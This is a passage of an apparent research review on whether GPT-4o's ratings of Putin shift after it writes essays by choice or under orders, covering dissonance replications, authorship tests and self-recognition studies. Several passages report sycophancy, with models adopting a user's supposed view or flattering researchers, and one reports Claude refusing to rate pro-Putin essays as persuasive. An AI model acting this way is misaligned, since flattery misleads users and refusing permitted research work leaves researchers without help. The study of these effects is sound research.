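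Coherence alone does not show what caused a shift, however. GPT-4o's answers to the four Putin questions were fairly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.84), but a favourable tone would raise all four together. All four scales also put the favourable answer at 7, so a general drift toward higher numbers would look the same. In a better related question, the favourable answer would be a low number. For example, a model that now thinks Putin's economic policies work should forecast lower Russian inflation. Such a forecast would rule out a drift toward higher numbers, though a model playing an admirer of Putin might give it too.

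Evidence quality is easier to vary. *Confident but Conflicted* (Lerman, 2026) challenged four models on 12 health claims, varying the authority of the sources and the quality of the evidence. Some models gave way much more easily than others, but clearly false claims persuaded almost none of them. Tone alone would not produce that pattern, since a false claim can be worded as warmly as a true one.

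Role-play is harder to rule out from answers alone, so Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also looked inside the network. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal state, to measure whether it represented statements as true. A prompt alone made the model identify itself as the character every time, but its representation of truth changed little. The role still had some effect, because the probe scored falsehoods the character would have accepted as less false than comparable ones. Using one probe for every prompt is also risky, because Lampinen and colleagues saw a truth direction reverse during a conversation. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues more broadly that matching internal states to everyday mental categories is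 too fragile without severe tests of behaviour.

Sturgeon and colleagues also ran such tests. They inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had made it, then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After fine-tuning on a character's answers, the model stood by the character's claims only 14% of the time. After more thorough character training, it did so 62% of the time, and it reasoned from the false claim in 70% of its answers to follow-up questions, compared with 35% after the simpler fine-tuning. The objection also hints at what the user thinks, so a model that gives up a claim may be showing sycophancy rather than a lack of conviction. The follow-up questions avoid this problem because they contain no sign of disagreement.

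## Testing for choice: the essays about Vladimir Putin

Since the 1950s, social psychologists have asked people to argue for positions they oppose and then measured whether their attitudes change. Lehr and colleagues adapted this method for GPT-4o. Choice is the critical variable in the human studies because, according to cognitive dissonance theory, people change their attitudes more after an essay they agreed to write than after one they were ordered to write. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-4o showed the same difference, tone carried over from the essay could not fully explain its ratings of Putin.

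### Dissonance and induced compliance in people

In Leon Festinger's 1957 theory, a conflict between any two related cognitions can cause discomfort, called dissonance. A cognition may be a belief, an attitude or the knowledge of having done something. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* explains that, in Festinger's theory, the amount of dissonance depends on the ratio of dissonant to consonant cognitions, weighted by importance. Someone who hates the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner feels some dissonance, and the pleasure of the meal with family reduces it.

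People who have a good reason for an act therefore have less need to change their attitude. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do an hour of dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than did those who got $20, presumably because $20 was reason enough to lie.

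Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. In a typical induced-compliance experiment, a student who opposes higher tuition fees writes arguments for raising them and then rates the idea. Under high choice, the experimenter stresses that writing is voluntary. Under low choice, the experimenter tells the student to write, which gives the student a reason for writing, as the $20 did. Both groups write the same kind of arguments, so any difference in their later attitudes should come from the choice, not the arguments.

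### Does choice matter in people?

The early evidence came from small experiments that found large effects. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper compared groups of ten students who wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus, and found a choice effect of d = 2.40. Meta-analyses of induced compliance found smaller average effects of 0.81 and 0.51.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a modified version of that experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Nearly all the laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the topic. Students in both choice conditions read that the university had finished collecting arguments against the rise and now wanted arguments in favour. Under low choice, the experimenter then told them to begin. Under high choice, the experimenter reminded them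 that taking part was voluntary, waited for them to agree and gave them a consent form to sign.

The high-choice students felt freer to refuse, averaging 6.50 on a nine-point scale against 4.44 in the low-choice group. But their support for the fee rise averaged 2.60 out of 9, against 2.66 under low choice (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). An effect as large as the one in the meta-analyses is therefore very unlikely under these conditions. Students who argued for the rise were still significantly more favourable to it than students who wrote on a neutral topic, so writing the essay seems to have mattered regardless of choice.

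Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, suggest that laboratory settings or changes over the decades could explain the failure, and they reanalysed the data by how much choice the students felt they had. That is a reasonable check, but nobody assigned those feelings at random, so a link between them and attitude change would be weaker evidence than the experiment. A better defence of the theory is that 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale. If the low-choice students also felt partly responsible, both groups may have experienced dissonance.

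The replication makes the GPT-4o result harder to interpret. If people don't reliably change their attitudes more after a choice, a model that does so may not be reproducing human behaviour. It could have learned the pattern from decades of textbooks that present the choice effect as established, or from ordinary writing in which people defend their choices.

### Study 1: the essay moves the ratings

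Study 1 took place in October 2024 and had 150 conversations: the 100 with essays about Putin and 50 with neutral essays. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it could choose which kind of Putin essay to write but that they needed more of one kind. After the essay, they announced an "unrelated task", repeated that the model should set the essay aside, and had it rate Putin on four seven-point scales:

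| Average rating | After praise | After neutral essay | After criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 4.71 | 3.91 | 3.17 |
| Good or bad for Russia | 4.57 | 3.03 | 2.44 |
| Economic policies | 5.23 | 4.67 | 4.07 |
| Visionary or short-sighted | 5.16 | 5.05 | 4.44 |

The researchers combined the four ratings into one score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score averaged 1.035 after praise, −0.002 after the neutral essay and −1.033 after criticism. The effect sizes relative to the neutral essay were d = 2.16 for praise and d = 1.80 for criticism.

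Praise added 1.54 points to the lowest neutral rating but only 0.11 to the highest, and the 0.11 rise could be chance. After praise, all four averages fell between about 4.6 and 5.2, close to "slightly good" on the scale. GPT-4o may have had a limit to how favourably it would rate Putin, whatever it had just written, which would leave the ratings that started high little room to rise.

### Study 2: choosing the essay or obeying an order

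For Study 2 the researchers registered their plan in advance and collected 900 conversations, 150 for each combination of three essay types and two levels of choice. The choice prompts were the same as in Study 1. In the no-choice prompts, the researchers demanded a particular essay. The combined scores, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

| Essay | No choice | d from neutral | Choice | d from neutral |
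|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.846 (0.407) | 2.01 | 1.241 (0.397) | 2.75 |
| Neutral | −0.100 (0.528) | | 0.005 (0.497) | |
| Criticism | −0.913 (0.654) | 1.37 | −1.081 (0.678) | 1.83 |

Without a choice, praise raised the score by 0.846 − (−0.100) = 0.946. With a choice, it raised the score by 1.241 − 0.005 = 1.236, so the shift without a choice was 77% as large. For criticism, the shifts were 0.813 without a choice and 1.086 with one, or 75%. Lehr and colleagues accept the shift without a choice as a sign that context-window effects may be contributing.

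The additional shift under choice was statistically significant in both directions (p < 0.001 for praise, p = 0.005 for criticism), but it was small. On the original seven-point scales, choice widened the gap between praise and criticism by an average of about a third of a point: about half a point for leadership and for Putin's effect on Russia, 0.3 points for economic policies and 0.06 points for vision.

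The effect of choice also varied across the individual ratings, which the combined score doesn't show. Choice strengthened the effects of both the positive and negative essays on ratings of Putin's leadership. It strengthened only the positive essay's effect on ratings of his impact on Russia, only the negative essay's effect on ratings of his economic policies, and neither essay's effect on ratings of his vision. If choosing its essay had made GPT-4o more committed to a general view of Putin, we would expect a more consistent pattern.

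### The argument from choice

This result contradicted Lehr and colleagues' prediction that a machine with no sense of self would respond the same way to a choice and an order. They ruled out carried-over tone as the whole explanation. They then argued that choice matters to people because people have a self that does the choosing, so GPT-4o must have some functional counterpart of a self.

But the offer of a choice is part of the context, as Cummins and colleagues point out. The earlier example of an admirer and a critic suggests how much that offer could change a prediction. After essays written under orders, the predicted chance of a "good" verdict differed by 10 percentage points between praise and criticism.

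Now suppose the writer may choose but knows which side the user needs. Most writers will help, so say a writer picks the requested side 96% of the time if they agree with it and 80% if they don't. Picking it is then only weak evidence of the writer's opinion, with a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.80 = 1.2. Combined with the ratio of 1.5 from the essay itself, this gives 1.8 for praise and 1/1.8 for criticism. The chance of "good" becomes 46% after praise and 32% after criticism, a gap of about 15 points. The gap for ordered essays is about 70% of that, close to the 76% in Study 2. I chose these numbers for illustration, but they show that ordinary prediction can produce a choice effect of this size without a self.

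### What differed besides the choice

Claude 3.5's ratings of all 600 Putin essays from Study 2 show only small differences between the chosen and ordered essays, which suggests that better, more persuasive writing doesn't explain the effect of choice. On a seven-point scale of how positively the essays portrayed Putin, chosen positive essays averaged 6.41 and ordered ones 6.28. Chosen critical essays averaged 1.14 and ordered ones 1.04, so the chosen ones were slightly milder, which should have reduced the effect of choice. Adjusting for Claude's ratings of positivity, clarity and two other qualities lowered the interaction between choice and essay type only from 0.563 to 0.528.

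This check makes a large difference in tone unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about the arguments. The researchers wanted to ask how persuasive each essay was, but Claude consistently refused to call pro-Putin essays persuasive, so they asked a different question: how satisfying the essay would be to someone who already agreed with it. A cleaner test would swap the essays, placing the ordered ones after the choice prompt and the chosen ones after the order, and then ask for the ratings. If the choice effect still followed the choice prompt, differences between the essays could not explain it.

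The prompts differed in more than whether they offered a choice. In the choice version, the researchers told GPT-4o "You can freely choose which type of essay to write", said they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other, and asked for an argument that Putin was "either a good or a bad leader". In the no-choice version, they left out this explanation, named the required side three times and ended with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin" (or a negative one). A difference in ratings could therefore come from the explanation, the mention of both sides or the unusual insistence. Vaidis and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving both groups the same explanation of which arguments the university needed.

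GPT-4o also made little use of its freedom to choose a side. Claude's ratings of the chosen essays vary so little that every essay must have taken the side the researchers said they needed. Among the 150 favourable essays, the standard deviation for the writer's apparent view of Putin was 0.28. A single critical essay among them would have raised it to at least 0.45.

A pilot experiment gives a rough idea of how much the wording matters, because it added a third version in which the researchers told GPT-4o that it had been randomly assigned a side. Random assignment allows no more choice than an order but is less forceful. The gap between ratings after praise and after criticism was 1.25 standard deviations after an order, 1.64 after random assignment and 2.15 after a choice. About 43% of the difference between order and choice therefore appeared without giving GPT-4o a choice. With about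 20 conversations per condition, the difference between order and random assignment could be chance. But choice produced a significantly larger gap than random assignment (p = 0.023), so the order's insistent tone probably doesn't fully explain the difference between order and choice.

In another branch of the same pilot, after GPT-4o wrote the essay, the researchers asked it to confirm that it had, or had not, had a choice. In the choice condition, it often answered that it had none. Lehr and colleagues note that this should have weakened any drive toward consistency, but the interaction between choice and essay type was about the same as without the question (0.94 and 0.91). This is some evidence against the idea that the effect depends on the model treating the essay as freely chosen, though the researchers did not compare the conversations in which it denied having a choice with those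 in which it didn't.

### Twelve pilot experiments

Before the main studies, Lehr and colleagues ran 12 pilots, all with GPT-4o. The first nine each used a single seven-point rating, so their results are easy to compare. The last column shows the gap in ratings between praise and criticism after an order, divided by the same gap after a choice.

| Pilot | Leader and rating | Asked to confirm its choice? | Gap after order | Gap after choice | Order as share of choice |
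|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Putin, leadership | No | 2.36 | 3.04 | 78% |
| 2 | Putin, vision | No | 0.56 | 1.08 | 52% |
| 3 | Putin, leadership style | No | 3.14 | 3.26 | 96% |
| 4 | Xi Jinping, leadership | No | 2.18 | 2.35 | 93% |
| 5 | Xi Jinping, leadership | Yes | 1.03 | 1.95 | 53% |
| 6 | Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, leadership | Yes | 2.00 | 2.67 | 75% |
| 7 | Putin, effect on Russia | Yes | 2.40 | 2.90 | 83% |
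| 8 | Putin, leadership style | Yes | 2.90 | 3.03 | 96% |
| 9 | Putin, economic policies | Yes | 1.03 | 1.67 | 62% |

The gap was larger after a choice in all nine and in the remaining three pilots. If choice made no difference, twelve results in the same direction would be very unlikely. Together with Study 2, this is good evidence that the choice wording affects GPT-4o. The size of the effect is much less consistent than its direction. In pilots 3, 4 and 8 the effect was under 0.2 points, and the researchers call those results inconclusive. Pilot 3 had another problem because ChatGPT's memory feature was on and saved something in every conversation in one control condition but in none in the other.

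Pilots 4 and 5 concern Xi Jinping and differ mainly in whether the researchers asked GPT-4o to confirm that it had or had not chosen its essay. Adding the question cut the gap for ordered essays by more than half, from 2.18 to 1.03 points, but the gap for chosen essays only from 2.35 to 1.95. Lehr and colleagues added the question to make the choice more salient, but most of the change came from the ordered essays. Discounting would explain this well, because a reader who has just seen the writer confirm that the essay was compulsory has less reason to take it as the writer's opinion. Each condition had only 20 conversations, and the rating question also changed slightly between the pilots.

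The instruction to ignore the essay had a similar effect. The gap after an order was 87% of the gap after a choice in pilot 10, which left the instruction out, and 63% in pilot 11, which included it. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o was trying to please them, especially after an order, and that asking for its "true perceptions" removed this flattery. Such flattery would make the choice effect look smaller, so it can't easily explain the effect. But the instruction could also help a model recognise that an ordered essay was not the writer's own view.

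Lehr and colleagues chose the version from pilot 11 for the main studies partly because it showed the effect of choice more clearly. Registering the plan and collecting new data protect Study 2 against a chance finding, but they don't make the result representative of other reasonable wordings, some of which had produced almost no choice effect.

### Why the effect sizes look so large

The gap between praise and criticism in Study 2 was d = 4.18 when the model was given a choice and 3.23 when it was not. Lehr and colleagues call these values enormous and larger than anything in research on people. But the standard deviation used to calculate d measures different things in experiments on people and experiments on language models.

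In an experiment on people, the standard deviation mostly reflects how much individuals disagree. The students' ratings in the replication had standard deviations of nearly 2 points on a nine-point scale. Repeated conversations with GPT-4o vary much less, for the same reason as the repeated runs in the grocery-shopping experiment. For overall leadership, the standard deviations in Study 2 were about 0.4 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Lowering the temperature would usually reduce these standard deviations and raise d, even if the average ratings stayed the same.

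In pilot 7, choice increased the gap by about a fifth, from 2.40 to 2.90 points, but d more than tripled, from 5.9 to 18.8, because the ratings after a choice hardly varied. In pilot 6, all 15 ratings after chosen praise were 5 and all 10 after the neutral essay were 4, so the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined. In pilot 8, the gap was slightly larger after a choice but d was smaller.

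The comparison with people also needs this contrast, because the classic human effect is the difference between high and low choice after the same kind of essay. In Study 2, choice raised the leadership rating by 0.33 points after praise and lowered it by 0.14 after criticism, which Lehr and colleagues report as d = 0.67 and 0.28. Dividing these differences instead by the students' standard deviation, which corresponds to roughly 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, gives about 0.2 and 0.1. By this crude conversion between different subjects and scales, GPT-4o's choice effect is smaller than the averages in the human meta-analyses but larger than the near-zero result in the replication.

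### Beyond GPT-4o

The pilots with Xi and el-Sisi suggest that the choice effect is not specific to Putin, but they do not show whether it occurs in other models. A thousand more conversations with GPT-4o would make the estimates of its average ratings more precise but would still cover only one model. Even the same model behaved differently through OpenAI's programming interface than on the ChatGPT website, refusing so many questions after the neutral essays that the researchers could not use those results.

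*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, from April 2026, uses Gemma 2, a Google model, to study a related topic, but does not replicate the choice effect. Its version of induced compliance is the older boring-task experiment. In one example, a simulated participant called Priya turns pegs for half an hour and is then offered $5 to tell the next participant that she enjoyed it.

The simulated person based on Festinger's theory works through a fixed series of prompts. The model summarises her situation, lists three relevant attitudes and three relevant beliefs, and checks whether any of them conflict. If it finds a conflict serious enough to cause discomfort, it proposes three ways to resolve it, such as changing an attitude or planning a different action. The model then adds the most plausible resolution to her memory, where it can influence later answers.

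These simulated people reproduced the classic results, but only after the researchers had adjusted the scenarios by hand. In early versions, for example, every participant waited in a café before the experiment, which created unintended conflicts for some characters. The simulations show that a language model can imitate dissonance when instructed to look for conflicts and resolve them. GPT-4o had no such instructions in the Putin experiments, so the simulations do not explain why its ratings changed.

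In people, affirming an important personal value can reduce or remove the attitude change that these experiments produce, and the researchers reproduced this in their simulations. This suggests another test, in which a model writes about such a value between the essay and the rating, and the result is compared with that of an equally long and equally positive passage on an unrelated subject. The passage about values should reduce the choice effect more if that effect comes from something like dissonance, while the two passages should make about the same difference if it comes from the wording of the prompt.

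## Testing for authorship: the same words as the model's own or someone else's

People who argue against their own view may change their minds because the arguments persuade them or because they made the arguments themselves. An experimenter can separate these explanations by showing the same essay to someone who did not write it. If GPT-4o rated Putin higher because writing a favourable essay had committed it to that view, the essay should affect its rating less when someone else wrote it. If only the essay's valence mattered, authorship should make no difference.

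### What a difference between authors would mean

Let D_own be the gap between ratings after praise and ratings after criticism when the model wrote the essays, and let D_other be the gap when someone else wrote the same essays. The valence-only hypothesis predicts D_own = D_other, and commitment predicts D_own > D_other.

A larger D_own would be consistent with commitment, but also with ordinary text prediction. Someone who has just praised a politician will probably rate him highly, whereas someone who has just read another person's praise may disagree with it. A model that predicts text well should therefore give more weight to what the current speaker has said.

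Equal gaps are ambiguous too, because a user's essay may influence the model in ways that the model's own essay does not. Suppose tone and arguments contribute 1.2 points to both gaps, and commitment adds 0.4 when the model is the author. A user who pastes in praise of Putin probably seems to like him more than a user who only asks for an essay, so suppose sycophancy adds 0.6 points in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Then

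D_own = 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.8

D_other = 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8.

The gaps are equal even though commitment contributes to one of them. Crediting the essay to a third party, with no sign that the user agrees with it, would avoid most of this problem.

### Ways to change the author

If a researcher saves a conversation in which a model wrote an essay and feeds it back in with the same role markers, the model computes the same keys and values for the essay as before, apart from small rounding differences. It can't distinguish the replay from the original, unless the original contained hidden reasoning that the replay leaves out. An experimenter therefore can't change authorship without also changing something in the context window.

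The simplest way to test for authorship is to put the essay in the user's message. This changes the role marker, but it usually also removes the model's agreement to write the essay and adds a hint about what the user thinks. If a different writer produced the essay, the words differ too.

Prefilling puts someone else's essay in the assistant's turn, so the role marker and the request are the same as for an essay the model wrote itself. But the model may respond differently to text it would have been unlikely to produce.

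A researcher can also leave the essay where it is and state who wrote it. This keeps the words and their position constant, but the model may treat the statement as false or ignore it. A phrase such as "your essay" may also work as a request to be consistent.

Whatever the method, researchers can reuse the same saved essays in every condition, so that differences between the essays can't explain the ratings.

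### Putin essays from the model and from the user

Cummins and colleagues repeated the first Putin study three times with the original prompts. They varied whether the essay was for or against Putin, and whether the model wrote it or the user's message contained it. They ran the first experiment through the chat interface and the second through the API. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single message, with tags marking the essay as the model's or the user's. The ratings followed the essay's stance in every condition of all three experiments.

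An essay can therefore shift GPT-4o's ratings even if GPT-4o didn't write it. The single-message experiment shows this most clearly, because the model had generated none of the text that came before its ratings. Commitment to its own words can't fully explain the original gap, and may not be needed to explain it at all.

Cummins and colleagues also say that the shift did not depend on the author. A valence effect in every condition shows that D_other is above zero, but not that it equals D_own. Their letter gives no effect sizes and no test of the difference between the two gaps. In Lehr and colleagues' second study, ratings also followed valence in both choice conditions, but the gap was 32% larger after a choice than after an order. An authorship effect of that size could exist alongside a clear valence effect in every condition.

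Testing the difference would not take many conversations. With n conversations in each of the four conditions, the standard error of D_own − D_other is

√((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²) / n),

where the s values are the standard deviations of the ratings in each condition. Using the standard deviations from the choice experiment, this comes to about 1.10/√n. Thirty conversations per condition would then give an 80% chance of detecting an authorship effect as large as the choice effect, which was 0.56 on the combined score. Showing that authorship makes almost no difference takes more. For a 95% confidence interval to run from −0.2 to 0.2, each condition would need nearly 120 conversations.

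The single-message experiment is also a weak test of whether authorship adds anything. All the text was in the user's turn, so the tag only stated who wrote the essay, and GPT-4o may have processed the whole message as a transcript of someone else's conversation. In the other two experiments, the user's essay could have hinted at the user's opinion, which might have made up for the model's lack of commitment to an essay it hadn't written. Because the experiments included only favourable and critical essays, they can't show how far each kind moved the ratings from a neutral baseline.

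### What the experiments leave open about choice

Cummins and colleagues repeated the study in which GPT-4o was always nominally free to choose. They had no condition in which the prompt ordered an essay, so they did not test the choice effect. That effect was Lehr and colleagues' main reason for proposing something like a self. The letter weakens the case that writing the essay matters, but it does not explain the effect of choice.

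In the abstract of their reply, Lehr and colleagues restate both original findings and say they have new data that "invalidate" the letter's evidentiary claim. The abstract gives neither the design nor the results, so it adds no evidence. Overturning the letter's main finding would require data showing that user-supplied essays have little or no effect on the ratings. A larger effect for the model's own essays would contradict only the stronger claim that authorship makes no difference.

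The most useful experiment would vary valence, choice and authorship together. If choice matters because the model becomes committed to its own essay, the choice wording should widen the gap more for the model's own essays than for somebody else's:

D_own,choice − D_own,order > D_other,choice − D_other,order

For the right-hand side, the prompt could say that another AI wrote the essay, either by choice or under orders. If saying that an essay was written by choice makes it more influential whoever wrote it, the two sides should be about equal.

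In 1967 Daryl Bem described Festinger and Carlsmith's boring-task study to people who had not taken part and asked them to guess how much a participant had enjoyed the tasks. Their guesses followed the same pattern as the real participants' ratings, as Bem's theory of self-observation predicted. Researchers could run a similar check on GPT-4o by asking it to guess how a stranger would rate Putin after writing an essay by choice or under orders. If those guesses showed the same choice effect as GPT-4o's own ratings, inference about the writer would be enough to explain the effect.

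### A planted answer called the model's own

Wang and Koch tested authorship by changing only what the prompt said about an answer's source. They used the same eight models and 78 moral dilemmas as in their experiment on distance. For each dilemma, they took a rating that the model had not favoured and told the model that this was its own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. They counted the model as committed if it then gave the planted rating a higher probability than its original answer. In the three models that they group as older, the source made a large difference:

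| Model | Committed when called its own answer | When called the user's | When called another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

Copying can't explain these differences, because the planted number was the same whoever it was attributed to. The results also support the concern about using the user as the "other" author, because GPT-4o adopted the user's supposed answer far more often than another AI's. A comparison with the user alone would therefore have understated the effect of calling the answer the model's own.

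In a separate comparison, the prompt presented the planted rating as a memory ("Note that your previous answer was X"), as a position to consider, or as one that some people find reasonable. GPT-4o committed to the rating 90% of the time after the memory and 29% after the last wording. The five models grouped as newer committed to it only 12–42% of the time after the memory. Attributing the rating to the model itself rather than to another AI raised commitment by 31–74 percentage points in the older group and 5–27 in the newer one.

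It is less clear that newer models in general resist the label better. The older and newer groups don't match release dates well, since the older group includes DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, and the newer group includes Phi-4, a small Microsoft model from December 2024. Wang and Koch also acknowledge that their sample can't separate a model's age from its capability. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is cleaner because both come from OpenAI. The commitment rate after the memory was 90% for GPT-4o and 12% for GPT-5.4.

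Unlike a neutral statement, the memory contains the phrases "Note that" and "your". Wang and Koch tested four models on 20 of the dilemmas with both phrases, each alone, and neither. Pooling the models, "your" had a significant effect and "Note that" did not, so they conclude that the possessive is responsible for the effect. This fits Qwen-3.7-Max, which committed 35.8% of the time with "your" alone, 32.5% with both phrases and 10.0% with neither. But GPT-4o committed often only when both phrases were present, at 80.6%, compared with 24.2% for "your" alone, 13.3% for "Note that" alone and 10.8% for neither. The pooled result is therefore a poor guide to GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the Putin dispute. Neither phrase had much effect on the two GPT-5.4 models.

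There is a simpler explanation for the result than Wang and Koch's comparison to human commitment. If the model treats the prompt as true, an answer attributed to it is good evidence of what it would say now, while an answer attributed to another AI is weaker evidence. The planted answer was only a number, with no essay or tone, so the experiment shows that a claim about authorship can matter but not how it would combine with praise or criticism.

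Wang and Koch also tested whether models still favoured the planted answers after a counterargument. Where a model had committed to the planted rating, it still favoured that rating 26–47% of the time in seven models and 86% in Qwen-2.5. For GPT-4o, the figure was about 24% whichever source the prompt had named. They suggest that the models defended these positions because they had committed to them a round earlier. But the counterargument came in an independent prompt that repeated the line that had planted the answer, so the model had no record of having switched, apart from whatever that line said. The repeated line may simply have kept some of its influence, particularly since this analysis included only cases where it had already worked.

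*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate identical work more favourably when it appears in their own turn than when a user presents it, but that merely stating that the model wrote the work has little effect. These results may differ from Wang and Koch's because a model can judge a piece of work by reading it, whereas a supposed previous answer to a moral dilemma gives it only the answer and its source to examine.

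A model's identity can depend on a line in the prompt. APS's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* describes work in which Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Banaji had GPT, Gemini and Claude pair positive and negative words with the names of AI models. On the web, each model favoured its own name, its company's or its chief executive's. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the API, and returned when they added a line from the web version identifying the model. A model given a false identity favoured that identity instead. An authorship experiment should therefore use the same identity line in every condition, especially if one of the essays is supposedly by "another AI".

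### Whether models recognise their own text

Cummins and colleagues argue that dissonance would require GPT-4o to distinguish meaningfully between its own text and the user's, and they deny that it does. Their experiments do not test this directly, because both kinds of text could influence a model's ratings even if it could tell them apart. Later work on other models shows that many of them respond differently to their own text.

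Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token as they read. They used entropy, as Sid-Ali did to measure wavering, but calculated it over all possible next tokens. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. For Llama-3.1-70B, entropy was lower when the text was its own and also when the text was in the assistant's turn, and each effect occurred without the other. The base version of Llama had about the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text.

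The difference between a model's own text and other text was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) in models with about 70 billion. The same paper reports a much larger contrast, with a median of 0.02 nats on Llama's own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, but that contrast also reflects differences in format and subject.

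Training affects which cues a model uses. In OLMo-3-32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the difference first appeared after training on example replies, and only in the assistant's turn. After direct preference optimisation, it appeared in the user's turn and in plain text too. Moving an essay from the assistant's turn to the user's might therefore lead some models, but not others, to treat it as someone else's.

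If lower entropy makes GPT-4o's ratings vary less after its own essay, Cohen's d will overstate the effect of authorship. Researchers should therefore also compare the rating gaps in scale points.

Some of what looks like a model recognizing its own text may only be familiarity. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the network represents how surprising each new token is, and that steering this representation towards low surprise lowers entropy. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so a user's essay in much the same style might seem nearly as familiar, even if the model doesn't represent who wrote it.

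They also tested whether Llama could report that someone else had started its answer. For example, they asked it to think of a food and began its reply with "Haggis is". In five subject areas, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56–0.99. The researchers then replaced the stored keys and values for the question with those from a question about haggis, and left the reply unchanged. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model seems to compare the reply with what the question would have led it to say. The replacement worked even when made after the reply was complete, which suggests that the model makes this comparison only when it has to give a verdict. The part of the replacement related to surprise had no effect on the verdict, so this ability seems to be separate from the change in entropy.

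Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then added an internal direction representing "bread" while the model processed the original sentence, before the forced reply. With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the direction after the reply had no similar effect.

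So the model's judgment of what it meant to say depended on its internal state before the reply as well as on the visible text. Among the models that showed this effect, it was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable and that the artificial set-up may not reflect normal use.

These tests are easier for a model than recognising whether it wrote an essay about Putin. "Bread" is an odd reply to an unrelated sentence, and haggis is an unlikely first choice of food. But a favourable essay about Putin is just what a model would produce after agreeing to write one, so if researchers put someone else's competent essay in GPT-4o's turn, the model might be unable to tell it from its own.

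Models also do badly at identifying their own writing without the conversation that produced it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that when ten models were asked whether they had written a text, most scored below 90% and did worse on longer texts. A model could score 90% by always answering "no" if one text in ten was its own. Most models rarely answered "yes", and they did little better than guessing when asked which of the ten had written a text. These results are consistent with the entropy findings, because a model can process its own text differently without being able to say who wrote it.

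An authorship experiment could check whether the model attributes the text to itself by asking it. The question should come after the rating, because raising doubts about authorship beforehand could change the result. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, study whether models can detect when someone has altered their side of a conversation. In one version of the question, they warn the model that someone may have inserted text, while in another they ask only whether it wrote every word of its earlier turns. The warning could make a model deny writing text that it did write, so the check needs conversations with the model's own essays as well as inserted ones.

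A model that recognises its own text may still accept corrections to it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted corrections to their own drafts. The models accepted or rejected fixes that the researchers had verified as good, and fresh copies that hadn't written the drafts judged the same fixes. Across 85 drafts, the original writers rejected 15.3% of the fixes and the fresh copies 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7). Writing a draft therefore probably didn't make these models much more resistant to good fixes on average. However, anyone could check these fixes against the task's instructions, and there is no such standard for a rating of Putin.

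A more direct test would change whether the model treats an essay as its own while keeping every visible word the same. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work on Llama-3-8B-Instruct that found an internal direction for self-recognition. Steering along this direction could make the model treat a text it was reading as its own or someone else's. Researchers could apply the same steering while the model reads favourable or critical essays about Putin, then remove it before asking for a rating. If the gap between ratings after favourable and critical essays grew when the model treated the essays as its own, and steering along random directions had no such effect, valence alone could not explain the increase.

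## Separating tone from evidence and from agreement with the user

An essay in praise of Putin makes claims about his record as well as admiring him, and the request for it may hint at what the user thinks. A higher rating afterwards could come from the admiration, the claims or the hint, whoever wrote the essay. Three comparisons help to separate tone from evidence:

| What the experimenter changes | If ratings follow tone | If ratings follow evidence |
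|---|---|---|
| Praise or criticism of an unrelated subject | Ratings differ | Ratings stay the same |
| Emotional or neutral wording of the same evidence | Ratings differ | Ratings stay the same |
| Strong or weak evidence in the same tone | Ratings stay the same | Ratings differ |

Belief-like updating should produce the results in the last column, and a context-window effect should produce those in the middle column. Neither column covers sycophancy, because testing for it requires changing whose opinion or behaviour the text describes.

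### Irrelevant words and unrelated subjects

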